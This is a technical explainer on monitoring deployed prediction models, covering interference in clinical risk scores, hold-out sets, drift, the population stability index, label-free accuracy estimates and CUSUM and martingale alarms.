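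Hiding some information from reviewers helps reduce bias in their labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* masks the pay in job postings when reviewers decide whether a job offers remote work, because seeing a high salary may make them lean towards "remote". The benefits agency can remove the scores, mix flagged and unflagged files, and give some files to two investigators who do not see each other's findings. Frequent disagreement would mean that the labels are too noisy to support fine comparisons. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because two investigators trained from the same faulty manual will make the same mistakes.

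### When a prediction changes the outcome

Interference occurs when people act on a prediction and change the predicted outcome. TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care with no additional treatment (*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, 2022). Once a doctor gives additional treatment, nobody can observe whether the patient would have developed septic shock without it.

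Such a system might flag 100 patients, of whom 40 would go into septic shock without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the cases. The hospital's records then show 20 cases among 100 alerts, so the software seems half as accurate as it is. A year later the model has become worse, and only 30 of the 100 patients it flags would go into shock without extra treatment. The staff have also grown tired of alerts and treat only a third of the flagged patients, including 10 of those 30. They prevent five cases, and the records show 25. The measured accuracy of the alerts has risen from 20% to 25%, although both the model and the care have become worse.

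In Feng and colleagues' readmission example, when clinicians concentrate follow-up appointments on high-risk patients, this bias makes the share of high-risk predictions that come true look too low and the share of low-risk predictions that come true look too high. Retraining on such records can be dangerous. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Women with high scores take aspirin, so more of them stay well. A score retrained on their records would rate similar women as low-risk, and doctors might not offer them aspirin.

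#### Methods that leave care unchanged

If clinicians treat some patients but not other similar ones, analysts can use the weights from the audit example. An untreated patient who had a 75% chance of treatment counts as four patients. This method fails when clinicians treat everyone above a cut-off, because there are no untreated patients to weight. Feng and colleagues note that an accurate algorithm makes this more likely.

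They prefer a method that needs no weights. The model in their case study makes two predictions for each patient, one with a follow-up appointment and one without. The monitor compares each outcome with the prediction for the care the patient received, and looks for any group in which the predicted risks are too extreme. The method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome, which no test on the data can confirm. If a nurse arranges an appointment because a patient seems confused, and nobody records the confusion, the comparison is biased.

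Feng and colleagues compared the methods in simulations in which patients' risk suddenly rose. A monitor that ignored interference was the fastest to detect a rise across the whole population, partly because its accuracy figure had already dropped when the software came into use, but it was among the slowest in other scenarios. Among the methods that allowed for interference, the check for extreme predictions was consistently the most powerful. Randomly assigning follow-up appointments sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received an appointment, because randomisation put more patients into that group and left fewer without one.

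A fixed cut-off gives another way to estimate an intervention's effect. Patients who score just above and just below it are nearly alike, but only those above it qualify for the intervention, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off can be attributed to the intervention. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) extends this design to models and cut-offs that change as results come in. The comparison is most reliable for patients near the cut-off and provides little evidence about those with very high scores, whom the intervention may help most.

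#### Pausing or randomising the intervention

The simplest solution is to pause the intervention and see how often the predictions come true. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that a hospital may have a team delivering the intervention, which would have nothing to do during the pause. A randomised trial lets the team keep working. The team treats a randomly chosen group of patients, and the rest serve as a control group for measuring how well the model predicts outcomes without the intervention.

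The drawback is that the analysis discards everyone in the treatment group. Chen and colleagues show why simply averaging the results of the two groups is wrong. They measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event scored higher than one who doesn't. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. The expected result of the averaging is

(1 − α) × true AUC + α/2 + βσ.

The constants α and β depend on the event rates and the share of people treated, and β is always positive. The important term is σ, the covariance between the model's ranking of people and the intervention's effect on each person's risk. A helpful intervention lowers risk, so its effect is a negative number. A model that gives its highest scores to the people whom treatment would save has a low σ, and the averaging lowers its measured performance because those people stayed well. A hospital choosing between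 two models this way could pick the worse one.

Their alternative is to reweight the treatment group so that it resembles people who received no intervention. One set of weights uses the control group to estimate each person's risk without treatment. Another corrects the treated patients' results for the estimated effect of treatment. The method averages the two. In tests on synthetic data and two real datasets, it chose the better model more often than evaluation on the control group alone did. It still needs a control group, so some people have to go without the intervention.

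### Leaving some people without the score

A hold-out set is a permanent version of the control group. Its members can receive any treatment, but their doctors do not see the risk score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that the organisation has to create this group deliberately. Patients whose doctors saw a score and chose not to treat them cannot serve as the hold-out set, because the doctors may have had good reasons for that choice.

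A larger hold-out set makes the next version of the score more accurate but deprives more people of the current one. Leaving out constants, let N be the number of patients over the whole period, n the size of each hold-out set and δ the time between updates. About n/δ patients go without a score. The rest bear a cost of roughly N/n because the score learned from limited data, and Nδ because it goes out of date between updates. The total is

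n/δ + N/n + Nδ.

Choosing n = N^(1/3) and δ = N^(−1/3) makes each term equal to N^(2/3), the growth rate that Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove under more careful assumptions. Any method that leaves a lasting bias in the score produces a loss proportional to N. If the population grows eightfold, the loss from the hold-out method grows fourfold and the loss from the biased method grows eightfold. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out set. Their result holds for large N, however, and in a small clinic the constants could easily make it better to leave the old score in place.

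The ethical objection to withholding the score from some patients is that their doctors knowingly go without something that would probably help them. A normal clinical trial can be defended because doctors do not yet know which option is better. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, accept that this defence is usually unavailable for hold-out sets, because a hospital would not be using the score unless it expected patients to benefit. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choice, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a score trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole hospitals chosen at random gives everyone in a hospital the same care, but chance then decides which hospitals' patients go without it.

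Chislett and colleagues compare two real systems. Scotland's SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors combine it with much else they know about the patient, so withholding it is unlikely to cause immediate harm, and Chislett and colleagues think a case can be made for a hold-out set. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its estimates for hospital patients every 15 minutes, and a missed warning could be fatal, so Chislett and colleagues reject a hold-out set for it, with or without consent. The distinction seems right, but it means that withholding a prediction is least acceptable where interference is strongest, when the prediction triggers life-saving treatment.

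The best time for a randomised comparison is at launch, when nobody knows whether the system helps. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using that trial to judge later versions too. It assumes that, for any given action, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) argues that this is likely to be false outside a narrow range of settings, because doctors trust a more accurate model more and may follow it even when it is wrong. The paper instead assumes that better performance improves outcomes when the prediction is correct and worsens them when it is not. This seems more realistic, and it means a hospital cannot assume that a more accurate update is safe for every patient.

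### How far clinical models have drifted

Direct evidence from monitoring live clinical systems is still limited, according to the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*. Kopanitsa's study is useful because it covers four systems that were in routine use for 18 to 24 months with no changes to the models or their cut-offs. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Kopanitsa compared the systems' results before release with those from month six onwards.

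| System | AUC before release | AUC from month six | Calibration slope before release | Calibration slope from month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Specialist diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and actual risk. A calibration slope of 1 means that differences in predicted risk match real differences. At a slope of 0.71, if two patients' predicted odds differ by a factor of ten, their actual odds differ by a factor of about five. AUC can miss this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. In the first six months, the AUC of the intensive-care model fell from 0.82 to 0.81, but its slope fell to 0.88. Staff who act on every patient above a certain risk need accurate risk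 estimates as well as a correct ranking.

Interference may account for part of the fall in slope. Ward teams acted on the intensive-care and sepsis scores, and treatment that prevents events among high-scoring patients would flatten the slope. Kopanitsa's performance figures compare scores with recorded outcomes and do not separate treated patients from untreated ones. The diagnostic system's slope also fell, which is harder to attribute to interference because treatment does not prevent a disease the patient already has.

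Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, avoided the problem by studying models that no doctor used. They built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. They trained the models on 2013 records from US veterans' hospitals and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The whole dataset contains 1.74 million operations. They also ran a second set, which software recalibrated whenever it detected that calibration was getting worse. It recalibrated twice for death, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

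Accuracy and calibration deteriorated in all three of the original models. Updating restored both for readmission. For death and pneumonia, it stabilised calibration but did not restore accuracy. However, the updated readmission model identified a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted than the original had in 2013.

"Accuracy" here means the share of patients placed on the correct side of a cut-off, and it can mislead when the event is rare. The model for death was 78% accurate in 2013. Only about 1% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been about 99% accurate while identifying none of the deaths.

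Davis and colleagues then looked for fairness drift, a change over time in how well a model works for one group compared with another. The gap in accuracy between men and women widened in all three original models. Updating brought the gap back to near its starting size for readmission, slowed its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. The gap between Black and White patients widened in the pneumonia model, which had been slightly more accurate for Black patients in 2013 but then lost accuracy faster for them. Updating improved the predictions for both groups but did not close the gap.

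One likely reason is that the updates were designed to improve results for patients as a whole, 91% of whom were men. Correcting errors that affect men will usually improve the overall figure more than correcting errors that affect women.

Tracking only the gap between groups can also be misleading about whether predictions are improving. For pneumonia, the original model's calibration stayed stable for women and worsened for men, so the gap narrowed although neither group's predictions had improved. Updating the model helped men more than women, which left a larger gap than in the original model.

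## Watching inputs and outputs before outcomes are known

The benefits agency has its claims and scores on the day the software runs, months before investigators establish which claims were incorrect. Staff can compare them with a baseline, and some newer methods use them to estimate accuracy before any outcomes are known.

### The population stability index

Banks usually summarise a change in scores, or in a single input, with the population stability index (PSI). Staff first divide the scores into bands. For each band, they multiply the change in its share of cases by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two shares, and then they add up the results:

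PSI = Σ (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share / baseline share)

Suppose the agency's bands move from 60%, 30% and 10% of claims to 50%, 33% and 17%.

| Band | Baseline share | Current share | Difference | ln(ratio) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.182 | 0.018 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.095 | 0.003 |
| High | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.531 | 0.037 |
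| Total | | | | | 0.058 |

By custom, a bank takes no action when the value is below 0.1, investigates when it is between 0.1 and 0.25, and considers rebuilding the model when it is higher. The agency's value of 0.058 is well below 0.1, even though high-band claims have risen from 1,000 to 1,700 a month.

The index is even less sensitive to a fault in a small group. The earlier fault doubled the share of two-job claimants in the high band. If their shares in the other two bands shrink in proportion, the index is about 0.0003 for all claims and only about 0.08 even for the two-job claimants alone.

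Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name of the population stability index and its two customary levels to a 1994 book by Lewis. Lewis gave the levels in an example and did not derive them from how large a shift must be to cause harm, or from how much the index varies by chance. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that banks use the levels without considering how often they give false alarms or miss changes.

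No fixed level can have a fixed error rate, because chance moves the index more in a small sample. When nothing has changed and the number of cases n is reasonably large, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for sums of squared chance deviations. Its degrees of freedom are the number of bands minus one. With three bands, the probability that the index exceeds a level c by chance is roughly

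e^(−nc/2).

At the usual threshold of 0.1, the false-alarm rate is about 8% for 50 claims, 0.7% for 100 and effectively zero for 10,000. With that many claims, the agency could lower the threshold to 0.0006 and still have only a 5% chance of a false alarm each month.

Small samples are a problem in banking, where some South African banks report portfolios of fewer than 100 borrowers. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, using 0.25 as the level above which a model should be rebuilt. With ten equal bands, 50 borrowers and no change in the population, the index exceeded that level 24% of the time. When they simulated a real shift with a true index of 0.1, the index exceeded 0.25 in 55% of the samples of 50 borrowers, but in only 0.03% of the samples of 500.

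They treat that last figure as a failure to detect the shift. That criticism seems unfair, since an accurate measurement of 0.1 should be below 0.25. The more serious problem is that nobody has shown that a shift starts to matter at 0.25.

Their remedy is to choose the largest tolerable change in any band's share and then test whether the real change exceeds it. The agency might decide that its investigators can handle 200 extra files a month, which is a rise of two percentage points in the high band's share. A rise of seven points would clearly exceed that tolerance, since chance typically moves the share by only about 0.3 points. A manager can argue about whether two points is the right tolerance, but would find it hard to argue about an index of 0.1.

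du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, suggest reporting how far the two distributions overlap. With bands, this means adding up the smaller share in each: 50% + 30% + 10% = 90%. The old and new shares would match if a tenth of the claims changed band.

None of these measures shows why the shares moved. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries as high-risk. In their example, a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for a marketing campaign, which adds one enquiry to everybody's record. The scorecard then rates many people as riskier although they are as likely to repay as before. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that shifts in two inputs can push the scores in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged,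 so it helps to check each input separately as well as the scores.

### Testing whether two samples differ

Staff can use a two-sample test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. In one such test, the permutation test, they pool this month's claims with the baseline claims, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measure the difference between the groups. They repeat this thousands of times. If 1% of the random splits produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

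The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, one of many measures of the difference, is the largest gap between the cumulative shares. In the agency's case, the low band's share fell from 60% to 50%, and the low and medium bands' combined share fell from 90% to 83%, so the statistic is 0.10.

Testing one input at a time can miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of all claimants rent their homes and half have children. If most renters used to be childless and most are now parents, the system handles claims from many more families who rent, even though neither share has changed.

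Training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones can catch changes of this kind. The agency takes 10,000 baseline claims and 10,000 recent ones, labels each "old" or "new", and mixes them. It trains a classifier on half of them and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and should be right about 50% of the time, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. An accuracy of 53% is six standard errors above that, so the two sets of claims almost certainly differ.

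The inputs the classifier relies on most also suggest where to look. Staff have to remove dates and claim numbers first, because these reveal which period a claim came from. If staff include the system's score as an input, the test can also detect a software fault that swaps claims between bands without changing the size of any band.

#### Why harmless changes look significant

These tests are too sensitive in large samples, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and, with enough cases, any real difference becomes statistically significant, however small. Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, compared the age, sex and cancer type of patients in a US registry that records more than 240,000 cases a year. Most comparisons between years were significant on a chi-square test,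 even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Yet Cramér's V, a measure of the size of a difference that runs from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.09 in those comparisons.

For example, men made up 47.3% of cases in the registry in 2015 and 47.7% in 2016. A difference of half a percentage point would rarely matter to anyone planning cancer care, but with over 280,000 cases in each year it is about 3.7 times its standard error. An organisation that investigated every significant result on data of this size would be investigating almost constantly, and repeating the tests every month also adds false alarms.

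A large difference can also be harmless. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data* points out that statistical tests on inputs are completely independent of how well the model performs. If many more claimants ask for letters in Polish, and the system does not use that answer, the test will report a change that affects no score. The test that uses a classifier to tell old claims from new ones has the same weakness, because it rewards the classifier for finding any difference.

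### Estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence

Many models produce a probability for each case, which staff can use to estimate how many mistakes the model is making. The probabilities have to be calibrated, so that 30% of the claims given a 0.30 probability of being incorrect are in fact incorrect. The calculation has three steps.

1. Each flagged claim with a score of 0.30 adds 0.30 to the expected number of incorrect claims caught, and 0.70 to the expected number of false suspicions.
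2. Each unflagged claim with a score of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the expected number of incorrect claims missed, and 0.98 to the expected number of correct claims left alone.
3. Staff add up the four totals over all claims and calculate whichever measure of performance they need.

If the agency's 1,000 high-band claims have an average score of 0.30 and the other 9,000 have an average of 0.02, the estimated totals are 300 incorrect and 700 correct claims in the high band, and 180 incorrect and 8,820 correct claims outside it. The system therefore catches an estimated 62.5% of incorrect claims. The agency's earlier random audit gave the same figures, but it required investigating 450 extra files.

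For a model that always predicts the more likely of two outcomes, the estimate of accuracy is the average probability that the model gives to its own predictions, or its "average confidence". Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, derived confidence intervals for this estimate and tested it on synthetic data under covariate shift. Average confidence beat more complicated estimators in many cases, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

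One alternative, described in *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025), estimates accuracy using a confidence threshold learned from labelled cases. If the model was right in 90% of those cases, staff can set the threshold so that 90% of them score above it. If 84% of this month's cases score above it, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

#### What goes wrong under concept drift

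*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that the three-step method assumes calibrated scores and no concept drift. The lender example from the first section shows why the assumption of no drift matters. With risks of 2% for steady earners and 10% for irregular earners, the lender's model predicts that everyone will repay.

| | Estimated accuracy | Actual accuracy |
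|---|---|---|
| Before | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| After covariate shift (half of applicants have irregular earnings) | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| After concept drift (irregular earners default 22% of the time) | 96.4% | 94.0% |

After the covariate shift, the estimate is exactly right, because the lender's model still gives each kind of applicant the correct risk. After the concept drift, the estimate does not change, because the model still puts the risk of irregular earners at 10% and the method assumes that figure is correct. Since the method relies on the model's own risk figures, it cannot detect that they are out of date.

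Calibration can also fail without concept drift. Suppose that half of the claims with a score of 0.30 come from self-employed people and half from employees, and that 40% of the self-employed people's claims and 20% of the employees' claims are incorrect. The score is then calibrated on average. If self-employed people later make up 80% of this group, 36% of the claims will be incorrect, even though the rate for each kind of claimant is the same. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this problem, called PAPE, which recalibrates the scores on old labelled cases and gives more weight to those that resemble the current ones. This corrects for a change in the mix of cases, but not for a change in how often claims of the same kind are incorrect.

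The error can be substantial. The intensive-care model that Kopanitsa followed had a calibration slope of 0.71 from its sixth month. With that slope and no other bias, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to a real one of about 83%, so an estimate that relied on the stated figure would be about seven percentage points too high.

### Disagreement between models

Other methods compare the deployed model with alternatives that fit the original data about as well. If the alternatives' outputs match the deployed model's on familiar cases but differ on new ones, the original data did not determine how to treat the new cases, and the deployed model's outputs there are partly guesswork.

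Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a monitor called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

1. The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each case instead of a single score. The average over this range gives the model's official prediction.
2. Before release, they draw many batches of familiar cases. For each batch, they sample a set of alternative predictions from the plausible range and record the largest share of cases on which any alternative disagrees with the official prediction.
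3. After release, they calculate the same figure for each batch of new cases. The monitor raises an alarm if disagreement is higher than in, for example, 90% of the familiar batches.

If the largest disagreement was above 8% in only one in ten familiar batches, a new batch with 13% would trigger the alarm. D3M doesn't need outcome labels or the training data once the model is in use, which helps when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping old patient records. Detectron, an earlier method that also uses disagreement, needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

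Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets in which a model was known to have become less accurate: heart patients from different hospitals, a new collection of everyday photographs, and slides of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals. They set the alarm level for a 10% false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of 10-case and 50-case batches in which each method detected the loss of accuracy.

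| Method | Heart, 10 | Heart, 50 | Photographs, 10 | Photographs, 50 | Tissue, 10 | Tissue, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 40% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Classifier test (old or new) | 15% | 98% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% |

The classifier test was the best method for batches of 50 heart patients, but it was useless for the photographs, where it raised the alarm less often than its permitted false-alarm rate. The disagreement methods were more dependable across the datasets, although D3M's results for heart patients were erratic. Its detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs, and it did worse with 20 patients than with 10.

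D3M's main advantage is that it is less likely to react to harmless changes. In a test on hospital records, the team trained a model on patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-yearly steps. Performance barely fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, performance dropped sharply and every method detected the drop.

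The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. Its proofs assume that the rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same, which excludes concept drift. They also show that the monitor can fail if the original model was poorly trained. The alternatives may then disagree with that model as much on familiar cases as on new ones, so a real loss of accuracy would produce no extra disagreement.

The argument that more disagreement means lower accuracy has a further gap. The lemma connecting the two applies only if disagreement rises by at least twice the total change in the distribution of inputs. Disagreement cannot rise that much, because the share of cases in any category, including cases on which the two models disagree, cannot change by more than the total. Therefore, only the experiments support treating a D3M alarm as a sign of lost accuracy.

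Disagreement methods fail under concept drift for much the same reason as confidence does. If every alternative model learned from 2023 data that irregular earners default 10% of the time, they will all still predict 10% after the true rate has risen to 22%. A model trained on this year's defaults would disagree, but the labels needed to train it are not yet available.

### A test with delayed fraud labels

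Solozobov tested several of these proxies together on 590,540 online card payments from a public dataset, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He divided the 182 days of payments into 30-day windows, trained a simple model on the first window and monitored it on the next five as if the fraud labels had not yet arrived. He tracked the distributions of the model's scores and of 52 inputs, along with the model's uncertainty, and combined these with the age and completeness of the labels into one overall score between 0 and 1.

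He then introduced artificial drift and counted a detection whenever the overall score fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without drift.

| Artificial change | Windows in which the proxies detected it |
|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs, growing over time | 5 of 5 |
| Noise in the inputs, and a growing share of wrong labels | 5 of 5 |
| A growing share of frauds relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

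In the third case, the score based on proxies ended at 0.294, the same as with no drift. A version that used the true labels fell to 0.008.

The result had to be zero because every proxy was calculated from the payments and the model, which were the same as in the run without drift. The experiment therefore demonstrates a logical limit of proxies but does not estimate how often they miss real changes in fraud.

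The relabelling is also an odd way to simulate criminals who learn to imitate honest customers, because it makes fraud rarer. By the last window, the fraud rate was 0.2% instead of 3.4%, a 17-fold drop. The model's F1, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are right, fell by about the same factor, from 0.142 to 0.008. If Solozobov chose the frauds to relabel at random, the model probably still caught a similar share of the remaining frauds, and F1 fell mostly because fraud was rarer.

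The perfect result for noisy inputs deserves as much caution. In the first monitored window, the proxies signalled a problem even though the noise had done no harm, since the model's F1 was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. By the fifth window, F1 was 0.123 with the noise and 0.142 without it, so the later alarms were more useful. The noise was also very easy to detect, because it pushed the measure of input drift far beyond the maximum that the scoring system could register.

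Solozobov lists four other kinds of proxy that the study did not test: disagreement between models, signs of trouble in daily work such as complaints and overruled decisions, outcomes that arrive early, and approximate labels from other sources. He rates all four as moderately able to reveal concept drift, based on his own judgment. Early outcomes and complaints seem the most promising, because they contain some information about what happened to people.

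### Which changes are visible without labels

The limit found in the fraud experiment applies to every method that uses only inputs and outputs. For example, the same claims could arrive in two different months and get the same scores from the same software, while people with two jobs make mistakes five times as often in the second month. Any figure that staff can calculate without labels depends only on the claims and the scores, so it is identical in both months. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise an alarm 5% of the time in either month, and more data will not help.

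*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) says that estimating performance without labels is feasible only under additional constraints. In practice, these constraints are assumptions about what has stayed the same, and staff cannot check them from the unlabelled data.

| What has changed | Can inputs and outputs reveal it? | Can they reveal the effect on accuracy? |
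|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases | Yes, if the change is large enough for the sample | Only if each kind of case still has the same outcomes |
| A data feed or the software | Usually, if recorded inputs or scores change | Not reliably |
| Both the mix of cases and their outcomes | They reveal the new mix only | No |
| Outcomes alone | No | No |
| The law, while the software stays the same | No | No |
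| Nothing, because the error was there at launch | No | No |

Real concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. When rents rise, for example, more applicants may also report debts, and a monitor may detect that increase. Such a change is not guaranteed, and it is least likely with fraudsters, who try to make their payments look ordinary. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a debt-collection scorecard can appear stable while inflation makes the same customers less able to pay.

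Naveed and colleagues call for more work on validating proxies. An organisation can do some of this itself by checking, each time a batch of labels arrives, whether its proxies changed when accuracy did. It also needs to continue its random audits while every chart is flat, because the charts stay flat when concept drift occurs without a change in inputs.

When a proxy moves, a small number of labels can show why. The agency's rise to 1,700 high-band claims has at least two possible explanations. If more people are making mistakes and the scores are still calibrated, about 30% of the high-band claims are incorrect, as before. If a fault has inflated the scores and the high band still contains only 300 incorrect claims, about 18% are incorrect. Investigators could pick 200 of the 1,700 files at random and finish those first. They would expect to find about 60 incorrect claims under the first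 explanation and 35 under the second, and either number would typically vary by only about six by chance.

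## Setting alarms for monitoring that never stops

Staff who test a system once may accept a 5% risk of a false alarm. If they repeat the test every week, the risks accumulate. Suppose the benefits agency runs a weekly test at the 5% level for a year, nothing is wrong, and the weeks are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 93%.

Recalculating a single growing total causes the same problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated streams of data whose true average never changed, and calculated an ordinary lower bound on that average that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound met that standard when they calculated it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. When they recalculated it as the data arrived, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon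 passed 10%.

One remedy is to divide the 5% among the tests. With 52 tests, each gets about 0.1%, so a weekly figure has to be about 3.1 standard errors above normal, instead of 1.6, to trigger an alarm. If the monitoring has no end date, later tests have to get ever smaller shares. Under one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas tried, the 52nd test would be allowed a false-alarm risk of only about one in 90,000, so it would miss most real changes.

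### Cumulative-sum charts

A separate test each week also ignores the evidence from earlier weeks, so a small rise that lasts for months may never trigger it. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, adds the evidence up:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h.

Here x(t) is the latest measurement, k is a reference value somewhat above the normal level, and h is the alarm threshold. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it, so a run of good months cannot offset later bad ones. Suppose the agency's audits normally find errors in 2% of unflagged claims, and the agency sets k = 2.5 and h = 1.5.

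| Month | Audited error rate (%) | Rate minus k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.8 (alarm) |

With 450 audited files a month, chance typically moves the rate by about 0.66 percentage points (one standard error). Even the 3.2% in month 3 is less than two standard errors above normal, but three such months in a row are hard to explain by chance.

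Staff usually set k halfway between the normal level, here 2%, and the level they want to catch, here 3%. Raising h makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. If the true rate stays at 2%, this chart raises a false alarm about once every nine years on average. If the rate rises to 3%, the alarm takes between three and four months. Doubling h to 3 would lengthen the time between false alarms to more than a century and add about three months to the delay. In those three months the system would miss 270 more incorrect claims than usual.

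For a single chart, catching the problem three months earlier is worth one false alarm in nine years. An agency that ran 200 such charts for different offices and groups would get almost two false alarms a month, and the higher threshold would begin to make sense.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) measured this trade-off for medical software. The team, led from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), simulated a daily performance measure that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 and had a standard deviation of 0.05. The table gives k and h in standard deviations, with k measured from the normal level.

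| k | h | Average detection delay (days) | Average time between false alarms (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 27 | 404 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 37 | 1,251 |
| 1 | 4 | 184 | 8,197 |
| 1 | 5 | 424 | 62,519 |

The long delays in the last two rows are partly avoidable. The drop was 0.6 standard deviations, so the usual rule gives k = 0.3, which the team did not try. By a standard approximation, k = 0.3 and an h of about 12 would make false alarms as rare as in the third row and cut the delay from 184 days to about 39.

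The team also tested a prize-winning model that looks for cancer in mammograms. It gave the model 100 cancer-free examinations a day and, after 60 days, began passing the images through a noise-reducing filter. The model then correctly cleared 87.6% of the examinations, up from 83.7%. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart detected the change in about four days and gave a false alarm roughly every 990 days.

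This speed depended on having 100 correct labels every day. The data also contained too few cancers to track how many the model found. A filter that removes noise might also remove signs of a tumour, and a chart of only cancer-free patients would show the improvement but not the missed tumours.

The optics society SPIE lists an FDA tool, AIM-CU, that calculates k and h from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the resulting delay, so staff need not find the two values by trial and error. But the chart needs an initial period of normal operation to establish the usual level and its variation, so it would miss faults present since launch, like OxRec's.

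### Betting against "nothing has changed"

To calculate how often a CUSUM chart will raise false alarms, staff have to know how the measurements vary when nothing is wrong. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the standard charts require very strong assumptions about the data both before and after a change. A conformal test martingale needs much weaker ones. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's wealth in a fair game. The method works in four steps.

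1. **Score.** The monitor gives each case a score for how strange it is. If the model predicts medical spending, for example, the score could be the difference between predicted and actual spending.
2. **p-value.** The monitor finds the share of all cases so far, including the new one, that are at least as strange, and breaks ties at random. If 9 of 99 earlier cases were stranger, the p-value is between 0.09 and 0.10. If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to take any rank, so its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
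3. **Bet.** An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after every case. Strange cases have low p-values and increase the wealth. If nothing has changed, p averages 0.5 and the multiplier averages 1, so the game is fair.
4. **Alarm.** The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches a chosen level c.

Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the chance of the wealth ever reaching c is at most 1/c. With the alarm set at c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts and however often staff look. The bound holds because the game is fair. If many bettors each start with 1 and stop on reaching 100, their average wealth cannot rise above 1. If more than 1% of them reached 100, those bettors alone would push the average above 1.

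If a change makes every p-value equal to 0.1, the wealth grows 1.4-fold per case, reaching about 79 after 13 cases and 111 after 14, which triggers the alarm. In practice, p-values vary, so the alarm usually takes longer.

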